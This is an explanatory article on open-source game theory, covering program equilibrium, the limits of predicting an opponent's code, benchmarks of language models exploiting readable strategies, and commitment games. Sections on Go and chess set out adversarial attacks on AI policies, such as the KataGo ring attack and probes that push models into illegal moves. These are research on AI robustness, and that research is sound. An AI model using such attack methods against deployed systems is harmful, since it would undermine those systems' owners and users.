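# How AI agents compete when they can read each other's code or policies

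## What it means to read an opponent

Open-source game theory is the study of contests in which each participant delegates its decision to a computer program that can read the other programs before it acts. Suppose a manufacturer's procurement agent is about to buy parts from a supplier's sales agent, and both agents are programs. The firms first exchange source code, so each agent receives the other's full code as input, and then both agents run at the same time. The sales agent ships either the agreed grade of part or a cheaper grade that passes for it. The procurement agent either releases full payment or finds a pretext to withhold some of it. Neither firm learns what the other's agent did until both have acted.

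Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, expect agents built on large language models to negotiate supply contracts of this sort. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that deploys it and receives its payoff. They argue that training the agents to be generous does not solve the problem, because a procurement agent that splits the difference when a better deal is available has failed its principal. Two such agents will cooperate only if each gains from it.

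### The contest underneath

The base game is the underlying game in which players choose actions and earn payoffs. For the parts trade, it is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences. Each player either cooperates (the seller ships good parts, the buyer pays in full) or defects. The table lists the buyer's payoff first.

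| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, such as "cooperate with probability 0.7". If the supplier cooperates with probability *q*, the buyer earns an average of 3*q* by cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* by defecting. Defection earns 1 + *q* more, which is at least one point for any *q*, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation.

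A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. Here, defection is the only best response to anything the supplier might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each firm earns 1 instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated.

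The calculation holds *q* fixed while the buyer's strategy varies, which is correct when the supplier can see nothing of that strategy. But if the supplier's program reads the buyer's program, *q* can depend on what the buyer submitted. In the extreme case, the supplier's program always does whatever the buyer's program does. The buyer then chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1, and the dominance argument fails even though the payoff table hasn't changed. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a player's choice of program can affect what its opponent does.

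In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other players' source code and picks an action in the base game. A Nash equilibrium among the submitted programs is called a program equilibrium, and some program equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma produce mutual cooperation.

How much a player can gain from reading its opponent depends on the base game. In a zero-sum game, whatever the reader gains, the player it reads must lose. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' payoffs add up to 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, so both may profit from an exchange of code.

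### Where the idea came from

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating even in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He reasoned that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called this "clearly an unusual argument" and proposed replacing the rational individuals with computer programs that receive each other's text. What a player knows about its opponent is then the text of a program, and there is no need to define rationality first.

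Howard took the idea of visible players from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested starting a game with an exchange of Gödel numbers, integers that each encode a whole program. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Howard's main result was a program that recognises its own text and cooperates only with copies of itself. Just before the article went to print, Howard discovered that R. Preston McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, treated the choice of a program as a game in its own right and extended the result beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the equilibrium and proved a general theorem about it. By then software agents were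 bidding in online auctions, and Tennenholtz's example comes from computing. Two programmers submit programs to a shared machine, and each program either opens its owner's disk space to public use or keeps it private.

The computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 are better known than any of this work and easy to confuse with it. For the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he recruited game theorists to submit decision rules for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The rules were programs too, but they could not read each other and had access only to the record of moves so far. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, cooperates on the first move and then repeats the opponent's previous move, which works only because there is a next round in which to answer a defection. Howard mentions one entry, by J. Graaskamp, that tried to detect whether it was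 playing its own twin, which took the opponent's first 56 moves. A program that can read code can recognise a twin before any moves are made, even in a game played only once.

### What is visible and what stays hidden

"Reading" an opponent can mean several different things. With source code, a reader can run the opponent's program to see what it outputs, or examine its text. Tennenholtz traces both options to John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions that a machine can execute and a file that another program can compare with other files.

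A neural network's weights are the counterpart of source code. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models this case by having each player choose a vector of parameters. A fixed function then turns all the players' vectors into action probabilities. The paper calls a game closed-source if each player's behaviour depends only on its own parameters, and open-source otherwise. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't make a game open-source unless some player's behaviour responds to another's parameters.

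In a small game, a policy may be just a table that gives the probability of each action in each situation, with entries such as "after a round of mutual cooperation, cooperate with probability 0.9". This is the easiest kind of policy to read because it states the behaviour directly, so nobody needs to run it. Policies written in prose are at the other extreme. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) count prompts written by people and interpreted by language models as programs, and Duclaux and colleagues extend the term to company bylaws and government constitutions. Anyone can read a prompt, but the behaviour it produces depends on the model that interprets it, so a rival who has the prompt but not the model knows only part of the strategy.

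An agent that can read all of its opponent's code still can't see the results of future random draws or data stored outside the code. If the sales agent's code ships good parts with probability 0.5, the procurement agent can learn that probability but not which way the draw will fall. Similarly, an agent's code may accept any price below a limit but keep that limit in a separate file. Howard addresses the problem of private data by defining a program to include any stored data it uses, so a player that remembers its past games becomes a different type of player. In practice, firms are unlikely to disclose all of that data.

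The theory assumes that the text a player reads is the text that runs, with no later edits. This is safe in Tennenholtz's setting because one shared computer receives the files and executes them. Two firms that run their agents on their own servers can't be sure of this, since either could send one version and run another. Access is often even more limited, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, because outsiders may be able to query a deployed model but not see its weights.

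### One submission or many

In the classical theory, the principals submit their programs once and simultaneously, so neither sees the other's program while writing its own. The programs read each other only when they run. The remaining question is whether either principal would have earned more with a different program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write Python programs that competed over ten rounds, playing ten moves of a base game in each. Before writing a new version for the next round, each model could inspect the code its opponent had used in the previous one. The program itself also received the opponent's current code as an input when it ran. Because the model saw only the previous round's code, a program tuned to beat that code may face a different version when it plays.

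When many players meet and the successful ones spread, researchers often turn to the replicator equation, which comes from the mathematics of evolution. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, let *f*ᵢ be the average payoff of that strategy against opponents drawn at random from the population, and let *f̄* be the mean payoff of the whole population. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

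A strategy that earns more than the mean becomes more common, at a rate proportional to how common it already is. (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who apply the equation to types of language-model agent, print it without the bracket. Read literally, that version would let the shares stop adding up to one; their description in words is the correct one.)

In a population split evenly between unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, a cooperator earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, a defector earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and the mean payoff is 2.25. The cooperators' share changes at the rate 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375, so over a short step of 0.1 time units it falls from 50% to about 46%. If the cooperators can instead read their opponents' code and cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, each earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, a defector earns 1, and the mean is 1.5. Their share then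 changes at the rate 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = +0.25 and rises from 50% to 52.5% over the same step.

Howard compared self-recognising programs with defectors in a tournament with five copies of each, in which every player meets every other once. With slightly different payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), each self-recognising program scores 13 points and each defector 9. The advantage is smaller when self-recognising programs are rare, because they hardly ever meet a copy. If their share of the population is *x*, their growth rate under the standard payoffs is 2*x*²(1 − *x*), which is never negative but is only about 0.0002 when *x* is 1%.

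### Why reading is not the same as predicting

A player who has the opponent's code may still be unable to predict what the opponent will do. One reason is that the code may use random numbers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models were markedly worse at classifying strategies that use random numbers than strategies that do not. A more fundamental reason is that the opponent's action may depend on the reader's own program.

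The obvious way to use an opponent's code is to run it. Program A receives the code of program B, simulates what B does when given A's code, and picks its action accordingly. If B works the same way, the simulated B starts by simulating A, which starts by simulating B, and so on without end. Each simulation needs the result of the one inside it, so neither program ever acts.

A time limit ends the computation but doesn't ensure that each program can predict the other. If both programs may take a million steps and B uses all of them, A cannot simulate B to the end and still have steps left for its own instructions. Two equally fast programs therefore cannot fully simulate each other, but a faster program can simulate a slower one. Howard imagined a "superior" program on a fast computer that always has time to work out what an "inferior" one will do. For any superior program, however, there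 can be another with a larger step limit that predicts it, so no program is superior to all others.

Cleverer analysis cannot replace simulation in every case either. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Rubinstein gives a version for two players. Suppose that a program P could always determine whether an opponent will stop when the opponent receives P's text. Someone could then write an opponent that runs P on the opponent's own text, then runs forever if P outputs "stops" and stops if P outputs "runs forever". P is wrong about this opponent either way, so no such P exists.

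Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the result from stopping to behaviour of any kind. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Whether a program cooperates with its opponent is one such property. Suppose we add an instruction to cooperate after the last line of any program. The new program will reach that instruction and cooperate only if the original program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether the new program cooperates could therefore tell whether the original stops, which Turing showed is impossible. By contrast, any computer can check whether a program's text contains the word *defect*, because this depends only on the text and not on what the program does.

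Both theorems concern methods that must work for all programs. A particular program can still be predicted, and one whose only line is "defect" is easy to predict. The theorists' usual remedy is to restrict what players may submit. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program must stop. Howard imposes a deadline. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every program stops when it runs on any other, which excludes pairs that simulate each other forever. Rubinstein leaves the programs unrestricted and instead gives each player a default action, which counts as its move if its program never produces one. If the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, then each player has a program that plays a best response to every possible opponent by simulating the opponent and responding. If two such programs meet and run forever, the defaults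 take effect, and these are already best responses to each other.

In other games, no remedy of this kind can work. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players had programs that correctly predicted the opponent and played a best response, the coins would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. At least one program must therefore fail, however fast it is and however much of the other's code it can see.

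In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to any action, so a player gains nothing from reading the code of an opponent whose move is already fixed. Reading code can raise a player's payoff in this game only when the opponent's action depends on the player's own program.

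## Exploiting a fixed policy that can be read

In most competitive games, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response depends on what the opponent does. An agent that can read a fixed opponent's policy can therefore work out which response earns the most, and the opponent cannot adjust. A poker program whose code has leaked is vulnerable to this, as is a Go program that a rival can download and study for months before a match.

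### What a reader can win

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game in which the winner of a round takes one point from the loser and nobody scores in a tie. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent that knows these probabilities can compare its own three moves.

| Reader plays | Wins | Loses | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
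| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The reader should play paper every round, for an average gain of 0.1 points per round. The reader knows about the program's bias toward rock before the first round, while an opponent who could only watch the program would need many rounds to find it. Over 200 rounds the program plays rock about 80 times, compared with about 67 for an unbiased program. That gap is two standard deviations, roughly the point at which an observer can start to rule out luck.

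More generally, suppose the program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. A reader gains *r* − *s* on average by playing paper, *p* − *r* by playing scissors and *s* − *p* by playing rock. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the reader can win on average. They are all zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are equal, so playing each move a third of the time is the only strategy that a reader can't exploit.

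Even a program that plays each of three moves with equal probability can be beaten if its opponent can predict its random draws. Programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number, the seed. An opponent with the code and the seed can run the generator in advance, learn every move before the program makes it, and win every round. Knowing only the probabilities would give the opponent no advantage, because it could not predict the individual draws.

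Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by a strategy's exploitability. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be a player's average payoff when it uses strategy *x* against strategy *y*, and let *v* be its minimax value, the payoff it can secure even if the opponent does everything to lower it. The exploitability of *x* is

*e*(*x*) = *v* − min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The last term is the payoff against an opponent that best-responds to *x*. In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is zero, so the 40-30-30 program has an exploitability of 0.1, a program that plays equal thirds has 0, and a program that always plays rock has 1. A good record against ordinary opponents does not imply low exploitability. For example, the program that always plays rock breaks even against an opponent that plays equal thirds.

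### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which each player has a finite number of pure strategies, and it states that

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*,

where *x* and *y* range over all mixed strategies. On the left, the player fixes its strategy and the opponent reads it before responding. On the right, the opponent fixes its strategy and the player does the reading. One would expect the player to do better on the right, but the theorem says that the two payoffs are the same. A player that chooses its probabilities well loses nothing, on average, by letting the opponent read them.

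The equality depends on the randomness. If both players must use pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1, because whoever reads the other wins. A program whose seed is visible is in the same position as a player using a pure strategy, because its opponent can predict its moves.

The guarantee also sets only a minimum. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each earns nothing on average against a program that always plays rock, while a player that could read the program could win a point every round. A player that always plays safe therefore gives up whatever it could have won from weak opponents. The theorem does not apply outside zero-sum games, where a player can even gain from being read.

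A safe strategy needs no randomness in games like chess and Go, which have no hidden information and no simultaneous moves. If someone wrote a program that played Go perfectly, they could publish the code, and no reader could do better against it than the value of the game allows. But full-size Go has far too many positions for anyone to compute that strategy. Existing programs approximate it, so their safety in practice depends on whether an attacker can find the places where the approximation is bad.

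### Language models with the opponent's program in hand

Small betting games are well suited to testing how much it helps to read an opponent's strategy, because researchers can solve some of them exactly. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator of new two-player betting games, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised a solution. Three language models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of these games. Other models then played single deals against the programs, given either the rules alone or the rules plus the program's strategy.

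Seeing the strategy raised the models' margins by 0.72 chips per game on the same deals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.30. The margin is the model's chip gain minus its opponent's, so winning three chips counts as six. For five of the games, the researchers also computed the best and worst possible responses to each program and scored the models from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
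|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models won nearly as much as a perfect reader could have. Llama, by far the weakest model in the study, scored the same with and without the strategy. Its margin across all 20 games rose by 0.45 chips, but the interval runs from −0.55 to 1.53, so it is unclear whether Llama gained anything. Having an opponent's strategy is not enough if a model can't compute the response. Because each match was a single deal, a model without the strategy had almost no chance to learn it from play. The advantage of reading would probably be smaller in a long match.

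Shadarevian and colleagues also had ten models play against exact equilibrium strategies in 27 games. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The frontier models may still be exploitable, just as a player who always chooses rock breaks even against one who plays each move a third of the time but loses to paper. The models rarely randomised as an equilibrium requires, and the strongest one almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. The researchers estimated that a best response would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models and 0.13 from the weakest. They assumed that each model's other moves followed the equilibrium, so these estimates may be too low for an opponent that can read the whole policy.

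A predictable policy can also be very hard to beat if opponents don't find a counter to it. In *TextCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play a strategy game through text, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games. In 93 of those wins and all four losses, it used the same opening, an army built around units called marauders. Opponents mostly failed to find a counter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 built units called strikers in all six of its losses to that opening, and in one game it completed seven strikers without defeating the marauder force.

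### Writing a program to beat a program

In a larger game, an agent that reads its opponent's code usually has to write a counter-program. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 75 programs that language models wrote for earlier tournaments. Most of the work concerns a target opponent whose code is hidden. A model watches the target play 20 opponents in each of five rounds, may write up to five opponents of its own per round to provoke informative behaviour, and then submits a program meant to imitate the target. In BattleSnake, where snakes on a grid look for food and try not to crash, GPT-5 inferred that one target discarded unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and broke ties in favour of vertical moves.

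The researchers compared each reconstruction's moves with the target's moves in the same situations. When every model used the same simple coding tool, GPT-5 removed 72% of the initial difference and GPT-oss-120b, the weakest model, removed 34%. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with a different coding tool and more reasoning effort. Stronger targets were no harder to reconstruct than weaker ones. Writing custom opponents improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average improvement was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

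An appendix to the paper describes what happened when models used this information to win. The target's program stayed fixed. A challenger model wrote a program to beat it and could revise that program over five rounds, each consisting of 30 simulated games, with the results available after every round. Some challengers saw only the rules, some also received the reconstructed code, and some received the target's true source code. Five challenger models played 20 targets, five in each of four games: BattleSnake, Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble. There were about 81,000 simulations in total. (The main text counts 540 tournament runs, which fits that number, while the appendix counts 720.)

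Averaged over games and rounds, every challenger won most often with the true code, less often with the reconstruction and least often with the rules alone. The paper gives win rates for individual games only as plotted curves, but it describes how the advantage from the true code changed over the rounds. The true code initially gave GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model a large advantage, but this shrank towards zero as the versions without code improved by learning from game results. For GPT-5, the distributions of win rates across targets were nearly the same in all three conditions. So for a strong challenger, reading the opponent's code mostly saved a few rounds of trial and error. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast kept their advantage through all five rounds because they hardly improved without the code.

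Rahmani and colleagues conclude that weaker challengers benefit more, citing correlations of −0.41 to −0.81 between a challenger's win rate without code and its gain from the true code. Part of this relationship follows from how the gain is calculated. It is the win rate with code minus the win rate without it, so an unluckily low result without code produces a large apparent gain even if the code was useless. A challenger that already wins nearly every game also has little room to improve. The results by round are better evidence because they show the uninformed versions of the strong models catching up.

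Two design choices also limit what we can conclude about exploitation from this experiment. The prompt that contained the opponent's code included advice to write robust programs and a warning against fragile exploits. A challenger told to win by any means might have gained more from the true code. The researchers also selected the targets that models had reconstructed most faithfully, so the advantage of reconstructed code over the rules alone would probably be smaller with a typical target.

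### Rivals that revise their code

The 75 targets came from *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a tournament platform on which both sides keep changing their programs. Eight language models competed in six programming games over 1,680 tournaments. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, the two models edit their own code, and then their programs play each other. Afterwards each model receives the logs but normally doesn't see the other's code.

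The researchers lifted this restriction in one experiment with Core War, a game in which two programs share a computer's memory and each tries to stop the other from running. Before each round, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received a read-only copy of the code its opponent had used in the previous round.

| Model | Rounds won with code visible | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
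|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

The three models played only each other, so they could not all win more often. The experiment can show which of them gained relative to the others, but not how much a model would gain if it were the only one able to read its opponent's code. Each percentage is based on just 20 tournaments, so a change as small as Claude's could easily be chance. Still, Claude opened its opponent's code in almost every round and got no visible benefit, while GPT-5 gained the most and rarely looked. The code available to read was always one round out of date.

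The transcripts suggest why access to opponents' code helped so little. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify what the models did and checked its judgements against human annotations of 100 transcripts. For every model except the Claude Sonnet models, more than 65% of rounds included edits that nothing the model had looked at could justify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in about a fifth. A model that doesn't check whether a change works will struggle to turn an opponent's code into a counter-strategy.

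Models also did poorly after losing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss, and fewer than 15% after five losses in a row. Part of this drop reflects stronger opponents rather than poor adaptation, since a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong one. Results were better in LLM Skirmish, another arena where models revise game-playing scripts over five rounds. When its developers simulated 7,750 matches between scripts from all rounds, four of the five models had improved notably after the first round. However, the simulation measures how well scripts do against a wide range of opponents, and a script can improve by that measure without doing better against a particular rival.

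The paper's comparison with human programmers is out of date because the models it tested are all from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the main tournament, did not win a round against a program written by a human expert. The researchers also ranked human-written programs in two ladders, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and no model they tested got past all the programs in either one. Later CodeClash scores compare models with each other. Zhang (2026), in *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, trained a small open-weight model on BattleSnake transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang had Claude rewrite each step to state what the previous output showed, what the next action was for and what it did.

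Excluding rounds with failed submissions, the trained model beat Qwen3 Coder Plus, a version of the model that had come last in the original tournament, 12 rounds to 0. It lost all 15 rounds to Claude 4.5. Training on unaltered transcripts from other models had often produced broken programs, so explicitly linking evidence to action seems to have mattered.

### Attacks on Go programs

An attacker that can run a policy as often as it likes can exploit it without reading its code. The best-known example is an attack on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far above human level. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much searching KataGo does before each move. Even without search, the version under attack played at about the level of a top-100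 European player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker had grey-box access, meaning it could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output but did not use the network's weights directly. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This applies the simulation method of reading an opponent to a neural network. During the match, the attacker could only place stones or pass.

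The resulting strategy lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring before KataGo recognises the danger. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. According to Wang and colleagues, it still won more than half the time when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateur players, because it learned to beat one superhuman policy rather than to play Go well in general.

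The attacker's wins show that KataGo is highly exploitable. Go is too large to solve, so no one can compute the best response to KataGo, and the attacker's win rate is only a lower bound on how much a perfect reader of its policy could win. We learn even less from a failed attack, because a different one might succeed.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on the reliability of learning agents, presents a method called MADRID that searches for game situations in which a fixed policy makes mistakes and collects a varied set of them. The method works with any kind of agent, and it avoids much of the computation of other attacks because it doesn't train an opponent.

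An attacker can also use the probabilities the target assigns to its possible moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies chess models that predict the next move from the moves so far, and tests whether an opponent can push them into illegal moves. One attacker checks how likely the model's most probable illegal reply would be after each legal move, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. Another uses a probe, a small model that estimates the board position represented inside the network, and plays the move that makes this estimate differ most from the real board. Neither attacker needs to train against the target over many games, because it can check the effect of each move before playing it.

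### When the target changes

An exploit can fail when the policy it was made for changes. Against the 40-30-30 program, always playing paper earns *r* − *s*, or 0.1 per round. If the program's owner changes the probabilities to 36-32-32, paper still earns 0.04. If the owner changes them to 30-30-40, paper loses 0.1, and a reader relying on the old version would do better to play at random.

In a single decision with payoffs between −1 and 1, the average payoff of a fixed response changes by no more than the sum of the absolute changes in the target's probabilities. In the shift to 36-32-32, those changes add up to 0.08 and the reader's payoff falls by 0.06. But a game of Go has hundreds of moves, and one different reply can turn a win into a loss, so a small change in the target's probabilities at each move can have a large effect on the result.

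A reader that fully exploits a target becomes exploitable itself. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so a target that has secretly switched to scissors takes a point every round. If both sides keep responding like this, their strategies can cycle. The reader can hedge by playing paper with probability *ε* and equal thirds otherwise. It then earns 0.1*ε* against the original program and loses at most *ε* against any other. With *ε* at 0.2, it gains an average of 0.02 per round but risks an average loss of up to 0.2, which is worthwhile only if the reader is quite sure that its information is current.

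KataGo's developers easily blocked an exploit, but the weakness behind it was hard to remove. In December 2022, they began starting about 0.1% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Against a network from May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when it searched. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the updated networks, and it beat those networks. It still used the ring attack, but in a game they published from this rematch, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

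KataGo's developers continued this training, and in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) attacked the later versions. One attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 network that used 512 visits per move, with a new trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no apparent reason. This "gift" attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, but another attacker, which used a ring, won 56% of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

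Tseng and colleagues also tried to prepare the Go program for new attacks. Over many rounds, they alternated between training an attacker to find exploits and training the program to resist them. The final program withstood the original ring attack but lost about 90% of games to a newly trained variant. The flaw might instead have come from KataGo's convolutional neural network, which processes the board through small local patches. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that ring attacks also work against five other strong Go programs, all of which use convolutional networks. So the researchers built a player on a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the board to each other. It played at just under superhuman strength, but the original ring attack still beat it.

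The attack thus carried over to a differently built program more easily than to a version of KataGo trained on ring positions. A change to the target helps if it corrects the mistake being exploited, which a new design may not do. Imperfect knowledge of a target can be useful for a similar reason. In RevengeBench, reconstructed programs differed from the real ones but still helped challengers win, presumably because the reconstructions captured the behaviors that mattered.

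FAR AI, the research organisation behind the Go work, reports in *Beyond the Board* that finding a new attack took more computation against the defended programs than against the original KataGo. It also found that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. But the attackers in its tests could always train against the latest version. A program whose owner updates it often, and keeps each new version from rivals until it plays, would be harder to attack than any FAR AI tested.

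## Gaining from being read: commitments, threats and races

Keeping each new version of a program secret makes sense in Go, where anything a rival learns can only hurt the program's owner. Outside zero-sum games, an owner may prefer to publish the program and give up the power to change it. Game theorists call it commitment when a player fixes its strategy, visibly and irrevocably, before the opponent chooses. Source code works well for this because a rival can check what the program will do instead of taking its owner's word for it.

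### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then plays a best response. In the standard example, two firms compete on quantity, and a firm that can commit to its output first gains an advantage. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains the advantage with a smaller game. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

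| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up earns the leader one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, and the leader earns 1. If the follower can instead read the leader's program, and the program always plays Down, the follower plays Right, which earns it 1 rather than 0, and the leader earns 2. A promise to play Down would fail because the leader would still gain a point by switching to Up, and a follower who expects the switch plays Left.

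The leader can do better still by randomising. Let *d* be the probability that the leader's program plays Down. The follower earns 1 − *d* from Left and *d* from Right, so Right is a best response whenever *d* is at least 0.5. Against Right, the leader earns 3(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 3 − *d*, which falls as *d* rises. At *d* = 0.5 the leader earns 2.5, assuming that the follower, which is indifferent between Left and Right, chooses Right. At *d* = 0.51, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader earns 2.49.

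This works only if the follower can't also read the program's seed. A follower that knows each draw in advance plays Left against Up and Right against Down. The leader then averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by always playing Down.

Committing to a single action can backfire, as publicly committing to rock does in rock-paper-scissors, but a well-chosen mixed strategy avoids this in two-player games with finitely many actions. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) compares the leader's equilibrium payoffs with its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. Ties can leave the leader with a range of possible payoffs, and the paper proves that the lowest is at least as high as the lowest Nash payoff and the highest at least as high as the highest. The theorem requires that the leader can commit to any mixed strategy and that the follower sees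 this strategy and best-responds to it.

As Conitzer explains, if the leader commits to its part of the Nash equilibrium that is best for it, every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response. A follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour therefore gives the leader at least its equilibrium payoff, and the leader may find another commitment with a higher payoff. The proof is harder when the follower may break ties the other way, but the conclusion still holds.

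Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The result also weakens when the leader can commit only to staying within certain sets of actions, as Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) show in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*. Under some such restrictions, the leader earns less than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same could happen to an owner who publishes rules that narrow a program's choices but don't fully determine them.

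Relying on ties is a practical weakness of mixed commitments. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is almost certain to be either a single action to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixture to which the follower has another best response that hurts the leader. In Conitzer's game, a follower who answers the even mixture with Left loses nothing and cuts the leader's payoff from 2.5 to 0.5. Moving to *d* = 0.51 removes the tie, but a careless or spiteful follower can still reduce the leader's payoff by 2 while giving up only 0.02. At *d* = 0.6 the leader earns 2.4 and the follower loses 0.2 by playing Left, so a leader who doubts the follower's precision should accept the lower payoff.

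Security agencies have used mixed commitments for patrols at Los Angeles airport and by the US Coast Guard, assuming that attackers watch before they choose a target. That assumption may be wrong, but in many of these games the same schedule works either way. If any guard or patrol that can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of them, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, in which attackers choose without having seen the schedule.

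Commitment of this kind doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the follower defects against any fixed strategy.

### Chicken and the race to commit

The follower in Conitzer's game has nothing to gain from leading. In Chicken, both players want to lead. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

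| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

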